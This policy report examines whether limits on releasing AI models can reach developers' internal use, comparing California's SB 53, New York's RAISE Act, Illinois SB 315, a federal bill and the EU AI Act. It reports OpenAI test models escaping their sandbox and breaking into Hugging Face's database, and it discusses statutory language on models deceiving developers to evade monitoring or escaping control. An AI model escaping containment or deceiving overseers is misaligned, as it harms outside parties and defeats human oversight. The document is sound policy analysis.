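# Whether limits on releasing AI models can reach developers' internal use of them

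## Why limits attach to release, and what developers do with a model before it

Rules for advanced artificial intelligence mostly take effect when a company offers a model to people outside it. One such rule, a release-based limit, bars a developer from releasing a model that reaches a stated level of ability, or allows release only on conditions. The developer may still lawfully train the model and use it internally, which means doing anything with it that doesn't make it available to outsiders.

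Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day) finishes a new model, and its testers find that it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The law forbids the release of any model with that ability, so the company never gives customers access. But its engineers keep using the model every day to write code and run experiments, and some leave it working overnight on the design of its successor. None of this breaks the law. The question is whether a limit on release can reach that work and, if not, which other rule could.

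The example is invented, and its law is simpler than any real one. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that US state lawmakers have so far managed to enact little beyond transparency duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, is closer to the example because regulators could enforce it only against systems that a company releases externally, according to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

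Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who worry that the models' power is growing faster than people's ability to control them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that people inside the two companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

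### From training to release

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the system operates. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In later phases, such as reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for completing tasks and trains it to decline harmful requests. From time to time the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point in training, which staff can run like a finished model. The model therefore has no single creation date. At this stage, normally only the teams that train the model have access to it. Safety depends more on who has permission to load the weights than on the model's behaviour, because an early checkpoint may not yet have learned to refuse anything.

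Testing overlaps with training. Safety and security staff set the model trial tasks, often in a sandbox (a computing environment cut off from other systems), and outside evaluators sometimes take part. Many of these tests use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has designed to comply with any request, because if a model refuses to write an attack program, testers cannot tell whether it could have written one. According to Transformer, versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model escaped from their sandbox and broke into a database at another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing them without guardrails.

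Internal deployment begins when the developer puts the model to practical use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use a slightly narrower definition, under which the system must be performing tasks and generating value. This excludes a tool the company is still building. At this stage, the users are ordinary engineers and researchers, and sometimes other AI systems that call on the model with few people watching.

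The in-house version of a model may differ considerably from the one the public later gets. Kwon and Casper describe the usual protections on a public model as training to refuse harmful requests, content filters and usage restrictions. In house, the company knows its users and controls the environment, so it can accept the risk of weaker protections in return for better performance. It can also let the model read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape the model's behavior.

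It is hard to establish how much of the daily work runs on versions without refusals. Kwon and Casper say that frontier companies often use helpful-only models for research and development. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies use internal systems with incomplete guardrails, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way. Outsiders can therefore seldom say more about a particular internal model than that it may lack the public version's refusals.

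There is much stronger evidence that companies deploy their best models internally. The evaluation organisation METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers increasingly use such models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

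Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026, shows how quickly a model can move from testing to daily work. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before staff could use it widely as an agent, carrying out long tasks on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that the most worrying behaviour was discovered only after this review, during monitored internal use. In the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic wrote that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with greater powers and less frequent human involvement than it had allowed earlier models.

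A release can also be partial. In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to chosen companies or government bodies, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The recipients are few and known, and the developer can set the safeguards to suit them. In a general release, anyone may sign up, users are largely anonymous, the full set of public safeguards applies, and the company meters and logs access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among the available strategies. In a hosted release, users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. The paper also notes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on release.

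A model doesn't have to go through every stage. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. The model in the opening case is also used only internally, but because the law requires it, against the company's wishes.

### How tests place a model over a threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as in cyberattack, biological weapons or AI research, at which a rule begins to apply. An over-threshold model is one that developers or regulators judge to have reached that level.

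Many rules use a different kind of cut-off, which is easier to apply. In a policy framework for the US government, Anthropic (2026) proposes covering developers whose models need more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company can work out these figures before it starts training, but they are only a rough guide to danger. Anthropic expects that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and says that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

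Nobody can calculate a capability in advance in the same way, so testers have to run the model. They first choose tasks that stand in for the feared ability. For cyberattack, Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview included two sets of security exercises, Cybench and CyberGym, and a trial on the Firefox browser. Testers then try to get the model's best performance by giving it suitable tools and repeated attempts and, where necessary, removing its refusals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* calls this full capability elicitation and lists it among the common commitments in developers' policies. Finally, someone compares the results with the threshold and decides whether the model has reached it.

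That last step takes judgement, because few thresholds consist of a score on a named test. A threshold such as "can break into well-defended networks without human help" describes what a model can do in the real world, and the exercises cover only a sample of that. Success is also stronger evidence than failure, because a model that completes the tasks can do at least those tasks, while one that fails may have the ability without the testers having found the right way to draw it out.

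The policies that METR surveyed provide for tests during training, before deployment and after it. A developer that tests only before release may find that a checkpoint its engineers have been running for weeks was over the threshold the whole time. Even when tests are done promptly, they always assess a model that already exists and that someone inside the company has already run.

### Three things a limit can bind

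A limit can bind training, internal use or release, and in the opening case each would forbid something different.

A limit on training would stop the company from creating the model or developing it further. If the limit were set in computing power, it could have blocked the training run before March. A limit based on capability could have taken effect during the run only if tests on a checkpoint had revealed the ability in time. In April, with the model complete, that limit could have forbidden further training and perhaps the training of a successor. METR found that some developers have voluntarily committed to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the matching protections are ready.

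A limit on internal use would require engineers to stop giving the model their code and experiments, although the company could keep the weights. Such a rule almost has to exempt testing, since nobody could learn whether the model was over the threshold or whether a new safeguard worked without running it. The rule can also be much narrower than a ban on all practical work. For example, the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 covers only one use, improving future models.

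A limit on release would keep a model from customers but let the developer's engineers continue to use it. How much the limit covers depends on its wording. If release means any access by outsiders, the limit also stops the company from giving a favoured partner access, which a limit on general access would not do. Anthropic's framework, for example, would require a system card when a developer deploys a markedly more capable model "for general access", and a restricted release would not by itself trigger that duty. "Deployment" is even more ambiguous. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most cases a reader could take "deploy" to mean more than public or commercial release. The same statute may therefore limit only release or also internal deployment, depending on how a court interprets "deploy".

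A company can limit pre-training, internal deployment and general release separately, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones. Anthropic took these steps voluntarily and can reverse them, so they don't show that a government could impose such limits.

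Anthropic's proposals for legislation changed in the same months. Under the June framework, an agency that found a violation could fine the developer, prohibit it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, require it to restrict access to models already deployed. The framework addressed internal deployments mainly through periodic risk reports, which would cover any internal model "substantially riskier" than those the developer serves to outsiders. In November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had long advocated risk assessments for "commercially released models". *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Amodei now wanted to require companies to assess the risks before they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and to let regulators block either step as well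 as a commercial release.

### Why lawmakers chose release

Under current law, both the release of a model and its internal use can trigger duties. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies, covers three regulatory frameworks that require developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use. A duty to report falls well short of a limit, however, and a lawmaker who wants to forbid something has practical reasons to start with release.

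Release is a visible event with a date. The company announces the model, customers sign up, and journalists, researchers and competitors start to examine it. If the company in the opening case had broken the ban, the regulator would have learned from the news that it had happened and when. Internal deployment produces no such public evidence, as Kwon and Casper stress; officials know only what the company chooses to tell them. Release also gives the regulator something fairly stable to examine. Customers build their own products on a released model and want it to stay the same, whereas a company can retrain an internal version, or connect it to other systems, from one week to the next.

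Release also resembles the point when ordinary product law begins to apply. A manufacturer may build prototypes and test them to destruction, and its duties to the public begin when it puts the product on sale. Transformer gives the example of a carmaker that lets employees drive overpowered trucks in a closed arena, where they may hurt themselves but nobody outside is at risk. Kwon and Casper trace the design of AI rules to this model of regulation, but they point out that nuclear plants in the United States have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit their trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins.

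A limit on release also leaves research free. Officials do not have to decide which experiments need permission, or distinguish a researcher's experiment from an engineer's routine use of the model. This helps safety research too, because people need to be able to run a dangerous model to study it or build defences against it. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.

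Limits attach to release because of an assumption, which Kwon and Casper describe as the belief that risks emerge from external use. The law in the opening case, for example, guards against a criminal with an account who tells the model to break into a hospital's network. If the company opens no accounts, that criminal has no model to use. On this view, the company's engineers are not a source of danger, because the company has hired them and knows who they are, and whatever the model does for them is supposed to stay on the company's own machines. Development is also supposed to come before use, so that a check on the day of release comes before any use that could hurt the public.

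## What US laws require for models used only inside the company

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for frontier developers that explicitly covers internal use. None of these laws limits internal use or release. A developer may sell a model over the threshold as long as it publishes certain documents. The state laws are weaker on release than the law in the opening case, but they cover more of what developers do internally.

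California acted first, enacting Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois later adopted much of its wording, so most points about its clauses also apply in those states.

### Whom SB 53 covers and what counts as deployment

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as enacted and reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, so a company comes under the act when it starts the training run, whether or not it ever offers the model to anyone.

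The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a poor guide to how a company uses models internally. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing could build the most capable model in the world and use it for research every day, and it would not have to report the risks to California unless something went badly wrong. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, which provides a way to correct this.

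The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count, so a company can send a model to outside testers without deploying it. Giving the model to a few companies for their own work does count, because the act doesn't distinguish between restricted and general release. A developer doesn't deploy a model when its own engineers run it. The act doesn't define "third party", so it's unclear whether another company under the same owner would be one.

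A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can put all this in a system card, and no official has to approve the report. The company in the opening case never deploys its model, so it would never have to publish one.

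### The duties that reach internal use

SB 53's other main duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. There must be a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that is already public and from lawful federal activity, and a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

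The act's list of incidents does not include AI research automation. A model that designs most of its successor poses a catastrophic risk under the act only if that work could lead to a listed incident, for example because the successor escapes control. A company has no separate duty to report that it is improving its models much faster than anyone can check them.

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it. It must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights against theft and tampering by insiders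 and outsiders.

The company must then follow its written framework. This requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to limiting internal use. If the framework says staff may run a model over the cyberattack threshold only on isolated machines, connecting that model to the company's ordinary network would violate the act. But the act sets no minimum standard, so another company could write only that a committee will review each case, and it would comply once the committee had met. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so engineers could work under looser terms for almost a month before anyone outside learned of them.

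A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the Office in writing. The duty covers only assessments the developer has made. How often and how thoroughly it assesses these risks depends on its own framework.

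Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The Office's reporting form must include whether the incident involved internal use. Most types of qualifying incident require actual harm, either death or injury after a theft of the weights or a loss of control, or a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. An incident also qualifies, even without injury, if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

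This wording matters in cases like the one in which OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's database. A break-in that injures nobody and causes far less harm than the act specifies would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer. A model that escaped through an unsecured route without deceiving its developer might not count, even though it had left the company's machines.

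### Penalties and confidentiality

California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them. The act doesn't let any official order a company to stop using a model.

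Amendments weakened the bill. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also replaced public disclosure of assessments of models for internal use with the confidential summaries to the Office. In the enacted text, the Legislature justifies the secrecy by saying that disclosure might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

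The Office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under the California Public Records Act. From January 2027 the Office must publish an anonymized annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but this report need not cover the summaries. The act expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but that clause does not mention the summaries.

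### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) has the same cut-offs and definition of "deploy" as SB 53, and nearly the same list of subjects for the framework. It is stricter in several smaller ways. The Office that administers the act, part of the Department of Financial Services, must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

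New York also has a rule that can apply before a company has anything to release. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. This does little to limit training or internal use, because the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and nothing about the model. A developer that ignores the rule faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of its share of the Office's costs. The act also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer that kept a model's training and use entirely in other states could avoid it.

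Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*) sets the same threshold for catastrophic risk as California's law, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must summarise their internal-use assessments every three months and report incidents within 72 hours (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

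Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, beginning in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The transparency reporting duties begin on the same date, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, the audit covers the framework, including its provisions on internal use. That version also requires a disclosure statement like New York's from January 2027 and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It contains no power to halt the use of a model, either.

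Regulators could enforce the federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, only against released systems. Kwon and Casper trace this limit to how the bill defines a covered developer and "deploy". A covered developer is anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and must take part in a government evaluation programme. The Department of Energy could ask it for code, training data and model weights. But the bill prohibits only deploying a system that has not complied, and "deploy" means to release the system or give access to it outside the developer's custody. A company that used a model solely for its own research might therefore fail to take part for years without the prohibition ever applying. Such research might not even count as "use in commerce".

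| Law | Does any duty begin before release? | Can the government stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (enacted September 2025) | Yes. Large developers publish a framework that covers internal use and send confidential summaries, usually every three months. All frontier developers report critical incidents. | No. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the developer's own framework. |
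| New York, RAISE Act as amended (in force from January 2027) | Yes. The same duties apply, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a model in the state. | No express power. Operating without a statement is unlawful, but the company can cure this by filing. Penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations. |
| Illinois, SB 315 (in force from January 2027) | Yes. The duties resemble New York's, with independent audits from 2028. | No express power in the engrossed text, which sets penalties similar to New York's. |
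| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Arguably. Developers must take part in evaluations and hand over materials on request, if internal research counts as use in commerce. | No. The prohibition covers only deployment outside the developer's custody. |

### Three gaps, tested against the statutes

Kwon and Casper examined SB 53, the RAISE Act, the federal bill and the EU AI Act in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They found three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight: the scope of the rules is unclear, compliance is assessed at particular moments while the systems keep changing, and regulators lack the information they need to act.

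Kwon and Casper object that neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, which they call the threshold that triggers the duties. Nobody can tell whether the word refers to the number of users, the length of time, or how far the company relies on the results. The text of SB 53 supports a narrower criticism, because "extensively" occurs only in the clause about reviewing assessments before a decision. The clauses on managing the risks of internal use and on quarterly summaries apply to internal use of any extent. A company could reasonably claim that a two-week trial by 20 engineers was not extensive and so needed no review beforehand, but it would still have to include any assessment of that trial in its next summary.

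None of the state laws defines "internal use", so it is unclear whether running a checkpoint as part of a test counts. The compute threshold also makes the laws' scope uncertain, because a model becomes a frontier model only once its training has passed 10^26 operations, and engineers may already be using a checkpoint from before that point.

Kwon and Casper use an example to show why compliance fixed at one point in time fails. A company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March its abilities may have changed a great deal, although each step looked minor. A company may also copy an assessed system into several variants and develop each differently. Internal use may have no clear start date, because a model can pass gradually from an experiment to something the staff depend on.

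SB 53's clause on modified models does less to cover internal use than Kwon and Casper suggest. They point out that the company itself decides when it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. But those disclosures belong to the transparency report, which is due only when the company deploys the model. If the model stays in house, even a modification that the company admits is substantial requires no new transparency report. The company must still file a quarterly summary, but between two summaries it could finish training a model, observe a full 14-day waiting period like Anthropic's, and then spend more than two months using the model to build the next one. The federal bill is weaker, since it treats deployment as a single event and provides for yearly updates to Congress.

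Lack of information is the most serious of the three gaps, because officials can't enforce a rule against a system they don't know about. Ordinarily a regulator decides whether an activity falls within its authority and then demands the evidence. Kwon and Casper explain that with internal models, the regulator needs facts such as how much computing power went into training and what the model can do to establish its authority, but it can't demand those facts until its authority is established. The federal bill gives officials the broadest power to request materials but the least means of finding out whom to ask.

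The state laws partly solve this. New York's disclosure statements, and now those in Illinois, will give officials a list of large developers, which California lacks, but the list won't include models. The quarterly summaries should reveal that particular internal models exist, but in the company's own words and without the test results behind them. SB 53 gives the Office no power to demand the full assessment or inspect the system. A company would risk a penalty for lying in a summary, but not for making an honest and reasonable mistake. Incident reports and, in California and Illinois, legal protection for employees who speak out can expose particular failures. In Kwon and Casper's view, neither shows regulators what normal internal operation looks like, so officials have nothing to compare a warning sign with. Illinois is likely to narrow this gap most, because its auditors will see more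 than its officials do.

### Whether disclosure is enough

SB 53's reasoning comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach to reduce material risks without giving up innovation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the argument a year after the act passed. Governments that legislate before they have enough evidence may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for evidence may leave the public exposed. A disclosure law is meant to ease this dilemma. Companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. Officials check the claims and learn what a stricter law should contain.

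This argument has some force for internal use in particular, because officials have little experience supervising a model that writes its developer's code, and a safeguard they required today might be useless within a year.

According to the Carnegie study, California is still setting up the system for carrying out SB 53. The state has yet to settle which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and develop a response to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each model builds a more capable successor. They regard SB 53 as a critical first step. One contributor to the study has since joined the Office of Emergency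 Services, and another has joined Anthropic, which supported the bill.

By contrast, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", though it accepts that the act holds developers to their own commitments. The group was objecting to SB 53 as a national model when developers had already found people using their models for cyberattacks. The objection is stronger for internal use, because lawmakers removed even the public transparency there.

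Much of the disagreement is about whether the evidence will reach someone who can act on it soon enough. For released models it has a good chance, since the reports are public and outsiders can test the models themselves. For internal models, the case for disclosure depends on summaries that the Legislature may never see. New York's law supports that case better than California's. Its Office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, must recommend any changes the law needs in a yearly report from 2028, and can consider further reporting requirements without a new statute. In California, the Office might read in a quarterly summary that an internal model can now break into well-defended networks. If the company had kept to its framework and reported honestly, nothing in SB 53 would allow the Office to make the company stop using the model.

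## Whether the EU AI Act covers a model that is never released

The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger powers than California's law does. They can evaluate a developer's general-purpose model themselves and fine the developer if it breaks the rules. But the Act never mentions internal deployment, so these powers may not extend to a model that a company never releases. In the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. He thinks the Act probably covers most internal deployment but accepts that the question is still open.

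### Placing on the market and putting into service

The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface, tools and permission to change files. A coding assistant, for example, is a system with a model inside it. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies that place systems on the market in the Union or put them into service there. For general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, the article mentions only placing on the market.

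This difference matters because the most important duties for an over-threshold model fall on providers of models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the cut-off in the American state laws.

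A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial ...", even free of charge. Most people would not say that a company markets a tool to its own staff, but Pistillo shows that a wider reading is possible. The Commission's guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a similar phrase in the EU's deforestation regulation covers goods for use in the trader's own business. Pistillo has doubts about this reading, partly because it would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

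"Putting into service" fits internal use much better. Article 3(11) defines it as supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, either to whoever will first use it or "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives engineers in its Dublin office an in-house coding assistant seems to do this. But the definition covers only systems, so it does not by itself extend the Act to the underlying model or impose the duties on systemic risk.

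### Recital 97 and the argument over it

Recital 97 may bring an unreleased model under the Act. Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles. Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". An in-house model can do little practical work without tools and access to data, so a company using one will normally build it into a system. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than the wide reading of "commercial activity".

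The recital then exempts some internal use, but apparently not for models with systemic risk. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duties on models "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A frontier model that only writes internal tools falls under both sentences.

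The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) resolved this conflict in favour of coverage by ruling out the exception for internal processes when a company's model has systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ is less clear. It counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union. It doesn't mention models with systemic risk that are used only internally.

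In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. She considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, which often involves internal deployment. Her article appeared on the legal site Lawfare after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and it quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

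The best argument against coverage rests on the wording of the articles, which cover systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but cover models only when they are placed on the market. The definition of a provider follows the same pattern, referring to someone who places a system or model on the market or puts "the AI system" into service. A court could conclude that legislators deliberately left out models put into service. Recital 97 could not then add them, because under EU case law a recital can help explain a provision but can't depart from it. Pistillo himself relies on this rule to reject a reading of another recital that would exempt more research models. The sentence on systemic risk can also have a narrower meaning, since the "relevant" obligations may be only those that apply after a company has marketed a model in the ordinary sense.

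Supporters of coverage can reply that recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means in Article 2. Pistillo also points out that if the Act left out general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would oddly cover in-house systems that run on weaker, specialised models but not those that run on the most capable ones. This is a good argument about the law's purpose, and the Commission's 2024 statement supports it. Coverage therefore seems the better reading for a model with systemic risk that staff use in the EU, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle this.

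### The exclusions for research and development

Even if the Act covers internal use in general, a company may be able to rely on Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that also writes product code or answers staff questions has other purposes and does not qualify. Recital 25 confirms that other systems used for research remain subject to the Act, and it treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research. The Act defines neither term.

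Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while its definition of product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to show how deception can survive safety training would be scientific research, as would studying how a network performs its computations. Finding ways to train commercial models more efficiently would be product research. Much of the work that companies want to automate is of this kind.

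Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison with chemicals has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and EU data protection law treats applied and privately funded research as scientific. The purpose of research can also be hard to determine, because a company may discover a new training method in a scientific project and then use it in its next product. A developer could therefore make a respectable case that a dedicated research model is exempt, but it would have to keep that model out of ordinary product work.

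Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo concludes that this exclusion ends when internal deployment begins, because a company can put a system into service for its own use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises the first version of his analysis, placed planning, pre-training and post-training outside the Act. Pistillo has since left open whether the exclusion covers all of these activities. OpenAI could try to invoke the exclusion for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

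Companies may benefit more from a less conspicuous exclusion in Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model. The definition leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market, and Recital 97 narrows this to models used solely for those activities. If a company never markets a model, the exclusion could last for the model's whole life, or it could never apply, because "before" could imply that marketing must follow. "Development" could also mean either work on the model itself or anything that engineers develop with its help.

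On the reading most favorable to the company, an in-house research model is not a general-purpose model, so the recital's sentence on systemic risk does not apply to it. How long this exclusion lasts also depends on the rule about building a model into a system. If the company counts as having placed the model on the market once it puts that system into service, the exclusion ends then.

### How the rules apply to three in-house models

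If a company uses a model with systemic risk only to write its own code, and some of its engineers work in the EU, it has probably put a system into service for its own use there. Under recital 97, the company would then count as having placed the model on the market, and on the Commission's 2024 reading it could not use the exception for purely internal processes. The company can argue against coverage by citing the words "in any case not apply" and the absence of any article on putting a model into service. Its case would be weaker if the code ran the service it sells, since the internal process might then be essential to that service.

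The company could also avoid much of the problem by blocking access from its EU offices. If only engineers in California use the assistant, there is no obvious "own use in the Union", though Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret that phrase. Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act can also apply to a foreign system whose output is used in the Union, and code it writes for colleagues in Dublin might count as output. But this provision applies to systems, so it wouldn't by itself impose the duties on systemic risk.

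The Act is much more likely to cover an unreleased model if the company uses it to run a product it sells in the EU. Customers might talk to a small public model while a larger in-house one checks each answer or handles the hardest requests. They never access the larger model directly, but the service depends on it. The European Commission's FAQ expressly includes internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to third parties. The company's best objection would be that the process isn't essential, because the public model could work without the larger one.

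That objection is stronger if the company uses the in-house model only to train the product, for instance by writing practice problems for it or grading its answers. The product no longer needs the in-house model once training ends, and the company could argue that human graders would have done the same job, only more slowly. The argument for coverage is that the product might not exist, or might be much worse, without the in-house model. Neither the FAQ nor recital 97 specifies whether "essential" refers to creating a product or to operating it. Under the Commission's 2024 reading, this question matters less for a model with systemic risk, provided the company has put a system containing the model into service in the Union.

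The case for coverage is weakest when a company uses a model only for AI research outside the EU. The company has not put a system into service in the Union, so its internal use does not count as placing the model on the market under recital 97. It can also rely on Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, would help it less if the research aims at better products.

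Pistillo describes one way the Act might still apply. If a foreign company runs an automated research system abroad and sends the results to staff who use them in the EU, the system's output is arguably used in the Union under Article 2(1)(c). But a company with no research staff in the EU would avoid this, and a successor model built by the system does not fit easily among the Act's examples of output, which are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. If the company later sold the successor in the EU, the Act would apply to it, but might still not cover the older model that built it unless that model's work counted as essential to the product.

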